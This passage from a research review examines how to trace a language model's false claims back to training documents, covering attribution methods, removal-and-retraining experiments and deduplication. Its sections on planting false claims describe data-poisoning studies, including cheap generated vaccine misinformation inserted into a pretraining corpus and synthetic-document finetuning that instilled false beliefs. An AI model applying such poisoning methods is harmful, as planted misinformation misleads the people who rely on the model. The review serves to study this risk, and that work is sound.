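A false claim often takes up only a few words of a long page, and many other pages use similar words about someone else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested both difficulties by fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts, such as functions that always return the same value. TRAK recovered about 90 percent of the documents stating the facts when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 percent when each appeared in 50. EK-FAC fell from 70 to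 45 percent. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the questions reduced TRAK's recovery rate to almost zero. In the Varnholt example, these would be pages saying that other people were born in Bergen.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If p is the probability the model gives to a token in the document, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

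where the log-odds loss is −ln [p / (1 − p)]. Suppose the model has learned a page so well that it predicts "Bergen" there with a probability of 0.98. The factor is then 0.02, and the one word that makes the false claim contributes almost nothing to the page's score. Words the model finds surprising contribute far more, whether or not they have anything to do with the question.

To fix this, they use the log-odds loss and count only the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top ten. In one case, the log-odds loss alone moved a document that stated the fact from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. Together, the two changes improved recovery by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and by 72 for the plain dot product.

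The log-odds loss also helped when the researchers tested causation on an existing set of facts by removing each method's top documents and retraining the model. Removing the documents TRAK chose with the new loss reduced accuracy by 40 percent, compared with 8 percent for those it chose with its original scoring. Counting only the top tokens made little difference in this test. BM25 did well across the invented facts because each function has a unique name. The name "Varnholt" is nearly as distinctive, so word matching would be hard to beat for claims about her too.

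Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining using models small enough to train twice. They trained one model on all of Wikipedia and another without the sentences that connect the two names in a fact, then looked at the 261 facts that only the first model learned. Influence methods should have ranked the removed sentences highly. At best, 26 percent of the top ten sentences contained both names. With K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, two-thirds of the top ten contained just one.

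Scaling every gradient to the same length keeps long documents from dominating, but the same study found that it also gives a single name great weight in a very short text. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22 percent of the top sentences, so a dateline can rank above a page that explains where someone was born.

Software libraries have made these methods easier to try. Sindlinger and colleagues used Bergson, an open library from 2026, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents another. The estimates still need checking against real changes to the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed training examples or changed their weight.

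## Experiments that add or remove training documents

A document caused a model's false claim if the model would not have made the claim without it. To test this, researchers can train the model again on the same corpus minus the document and ask the same question. Because a model gives each possible answer with some probability, the effect is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(claim after training on the whole corpus) − P(claim after training without the document)

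Suppose a model gives Bergen as Varnholt's birthplace 60 percent of the time, and a model retrained without one false page gives it 55 percent of the time. The page accounts for 5 points, and the other 55 come from elsewhere. It is easier to measure how one more training step on the page would change a finished model, which is what the tail-patch test does.

Chance also affects the comparison. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) got different results when they repeated a stretch of training on identical data in the same order. They attribute this to noise from spreading the work over many graphics processors. A difference of 5 points between two single runs could therefore be due to chance, so researchers need several runs with the page and several without it.

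### Why removing one copy reveals little

Copies of a false claim make the test harder to interpret. Suppose 50 pages falsely say that Varnholt was born in Bergen. For simplicity, assume that each page independently has a 10 percent chance of teaching the model this answer, and that a model that hasn't learned it from any page still guesses Bergen 4 percent of the time. With n of these pages in the corpus, the chance of the false answer is 1 − 0.96 × 0.9ⁿ.

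| Pages left in the corpus | Chance that the model answers Bergen |
|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% |
| 49 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 66.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 0 | 4.0% |

Removing one of the 50 pages lowers the chance that the model answers Bergen by about 0.05 percentage points. If someone retrained the model 50 times, leaving out a different page each time, the 50 effects would add up to less than 3 points, although the pages together raise the chance by more than 95. A test of the claim's origin therefore has to remove all 50 pages at once. If the search misses ten of them, the model will still usually answer Bergen.

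Fifty copies is a small number for a web corpus. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times in C4.

Deleting every exact copy of a passage from the training data often doesn't stop a model from reproducing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch. They collected 50-token passages whose second half a model reproduced exactly when given the first half, deleted every exact occurrence from the data, and trained again. The new model still completed about 40 percent of the passages. Some of these had near-duplicates in the corpus, and others shared shorter runs of text with documents that remained. A few followed a pattern, such as counting,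 that a model can continue without having seen the passage. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1 percent. A false claim, such as a wrong birthplace, can be worded in many ways, so deleting exact matches would probably leave even more of its sources in place.

The most widely copied text is the hardest to remove from training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared a model trained on C4 with one trained on a version without repeated 50-token strings. Among passages that originally occurred fewer than 35 times, removing the repeats reduced the share memorized from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. It made no difference for passages that had occurred more than about 100 times, probably because enough near-copies remained in the data.

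A document can affect whether a model produces a piece of text even if the document does not contain that text. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined 177 email addresses that models had started to reproduce after a further round of fine-tuning. The researchers deleted text that overlapped with the addresses, such as the owners' names, and repeated the round from the copy of the model saved before it. All but 10 of the addresses disappeared from the models' output. The data had no exact duplicates of the emails, so partial overlaps seem to have been enough to make the models reproduce them.

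### Removing the support for correct answers

The largest removal experiments have dealt with correct answers. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. On another question set, people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder.

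To test for cause, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4. They took 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted every document that mentioned both the name in a question and the name in its answer, and trained a second model on the remaining 70 percent or so of C4. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many matching documents before the deletion, and about as badly as the first on questions that had few. The paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart.

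Deleting so much text created another problem, because the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps and was somewhat weaker overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but accuracy on those questions could have fallen because the documents were missing or because the model was weaker. A weaker model would also lose the most accuracy on common facts, since the original model answered few questions about rare facts correctly and its accuracy there could not fall much. A better comparison would have been with questions about equally common facts whose documents stayed in the corpus.

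The matching was also loose. Of 300 matched documents checked by hand, only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

Nadkarni and colleagues included a comparison group and changed much less text. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, because Ai2 publishes intermediate copies of them along with the training data in order. The experiment had four steps:

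1. Find facts that the model first got right at a particular copy and kept getting right afterward.
2. Go back to an earlier copy, 500 training steps before for the small model or 150 for the large one.
3. In the data for those steps, replace every document that names both the subject and the answer with an unrelated document.
4. Repeat the training to the same point, five times, and test the facts again.

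Accuracy on the targeted facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always choosing the most common answer to that type of question. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that named either the subject or the answer, up to 44 percent of the documents.

Documents with both names therefore helped the model learn these facts, but they don't fully explain how it learned them. The experiment did not change the documents the model had trained on earlier. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that chains of documents may also link two names that never occur together. Likewise, a model may still give the false answer after someone deletes every page that mentions both Varnholt and Bergen, even if those pages had contributed to that answer.

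For questions that do not reduce to a pair of names, the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents that a search method ranked highest for each question and its correct answer. The table shows the percentage of recently learned questions that the models still answered correctly, averaged over three runs. Guessing the most common option would score 25 to 28 percent.

| Question set | Model size | Original data | Without top embedding-search documents | Without top BM25 documents |
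|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1 billion | 89.8 | 86.0 | 76.0 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 7 billion | 84.8 | 57.1 | 46.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1 billion | 88.7 | 78.0 | 70.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 7 billion | 78.0 | 70.0 | 65.3 |
| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 89.8 | 59.4 | 48.3 |
| SciQ (science) | 7 billion | 80.6 | 55.0 | 50.6 |

Removing BM25's documents did more damage in all six cases, so simple word matching found text that mattered. The experiment did not include a gradient method, so it does not show whether TrackStar's advantage over BM25 in the tail-patch test holds when documents are actually removed.

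Moving relevant documents earlier in training had the opposite effect. When the documents that BM25 retrieved for SciQ questions were moved earlier, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 59.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 11.9 percent at the same point in the original training.

### Planting false claims

Removing documents tests whether the model needed them to make a claim, while adding documents tests whether they are enough to produce it. Researchers who add documents can also invent a claim that the corpus doesn't contain, so they don't have to search for hidden copies of it.

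Ai2's *studying how models learn* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted new information into OLMo's training data about every 100 steps and left the rest of each batch unchanged. The model's confidence in a new fact jumped right after the fact appeared, faded as training continued on other text, and jumped again when the fact reappeared. So a false page that appears only once, early in pretraining, may have little effect on the finished model.

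In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues planted medical misinformation in the Pile to imitate an attacker who posts false articles online for developers to collect. AHRQ, a US health agency, summarizes the study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The main result, quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, was that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation produced 4.8 percent more harmful content. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

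The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* says that the increase was in responses to adversarial prompts, which are designed to elicit bad answers, and that the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not change. Outsiders cannot change GPT-4's pretraining data, although NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, gives the impression that the researchers put the misinformation into GPT-4.

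The planted text was only 0.001 percent of the training tokens, but most of the other tokens had nothing to do with vaccines, so two thousand articles could be a substantial part of the training data on that subject. It is also unclear whether the share or the number of articles matters more. In OLMo 2's much larger pretraining corpus, the same share would be about 46 million tokens, or 92,000 articles of that length. The 4.8 percent figure counts harmful content in general, so it doesn't measure how often the models repeated any particular planted statement.

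A 2026 version of Olmo 3 7B provides a more direct measurement. The developer trained the existing model further on about 160 million tokens, according to the model card on the site of FriendliAI, a company that hosts models. Planted documents made up 4.9 percent of those tokens, and almost all the rest was ordinary text from Dolma 3. The mix had 8,000 documents for each of two false claims. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, about 100 degrees hotter than usual, and the other was an invented theory about the geology of Antarctica. After two passes through the data, the model expressed the false beliefs at rates of 65 and 82.5 percent, compared with 5 percent before.

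The planted documents almost certainly caused the rise, because ordinary web text is very unlikely to have taught the model an invented geological theory. The ideal comparison would have been a second model trained only on the ordinary text, but the card does not mention one. The percentages would fit a test with 40 questions, which would have a margin of error of about 15 points, far too small to explain the change.

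The same model also shows that training on a text doesn't guarantee an effect. Its training mix included 1,500 paraphrases of 500 questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but its benchmark scores did not improve. Three paraphrases per question may have been too few, or perhaps text about a calculation is harder to turn into a correct answer than a plain claim about cakes.

The false documents came from *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studied how deeply models absorb such claims. The study used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a claim as true. It also had Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, rate how realistic 40 documents from each set looked. The model rated many of them as obviously synthetic, yet it adopted the claims when trained on the documents. A page can therefore affect a model even if the same model,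 when asked, would judge it unreliable.

Repeating a claim is only a shallow sign that a model has absorbed it. Anthropic's account of the study lists three further tests: whether the model uses the claim when reasoning about related matters, whether it stands by the claim when another model argues against it, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true claims.

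### Scoring attribution methods on planted claims

The Olmo 3 model can be used to test attribution methods because its developer knows exactly which documents contain the false claims. When the model recommends baking a cake at 450°F, a good method should rank the cake documents first. The card gives no scores for any method. The closest published results are from the planted-fact tests by Jiao and colleagues, where the best methods placed 63 percent of the responsible examples in the top 50.

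High scores on the Olmo 3 model would also be less impressive than they sound. With 8,000 documents promoting one claim, a method could fill its top ten results with them and still miss nearly all the rest. Finding the only page that says Varnholt was born in Bergen would be much harder.

Planted text may also affect claims it never mentions. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that after training on the cake documents, a model's internal representations separated true statements from false ones less clearly. Training on neutral dialogues did not have this effect. The experiment measured internal activity, and the model may not have given more false answers. If it did, a document about cakes could contribute to an error about a cartographer, and searching for the false claim would not find that document. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) goes further and argues that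 looking for the responsible documents misdescribes fine-tuning, because models often learn broad concepts.

### From planted claims to ordinary errors

Repeated false text can clearly teach a model a false claim. But the planted claims had unusual advantages. Thousands of documents agreed on each one, and the Olmo 3 model trained on them last, with no further pretraining to weaken their effect. An ordinary mistake about a birthplace might appear on three pages, against forty correct ones, trillions of tokens before training ends. The success rates of 65 and 82.5 percent don't measure how often a model retains such a mistake, or how many of its everyday errors come from one.

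To find out, researchers would have to take false claims that a model makes in ordinary use, delete every page that states them, and retrain the model several times. As a control, they would also have to delete the same number of unrelated pages in a separate set of runs, just as a match rate needs a control search. With the smallest Olmicro model, each run takes about a day, so ten runs of each kind would take about three weeks.
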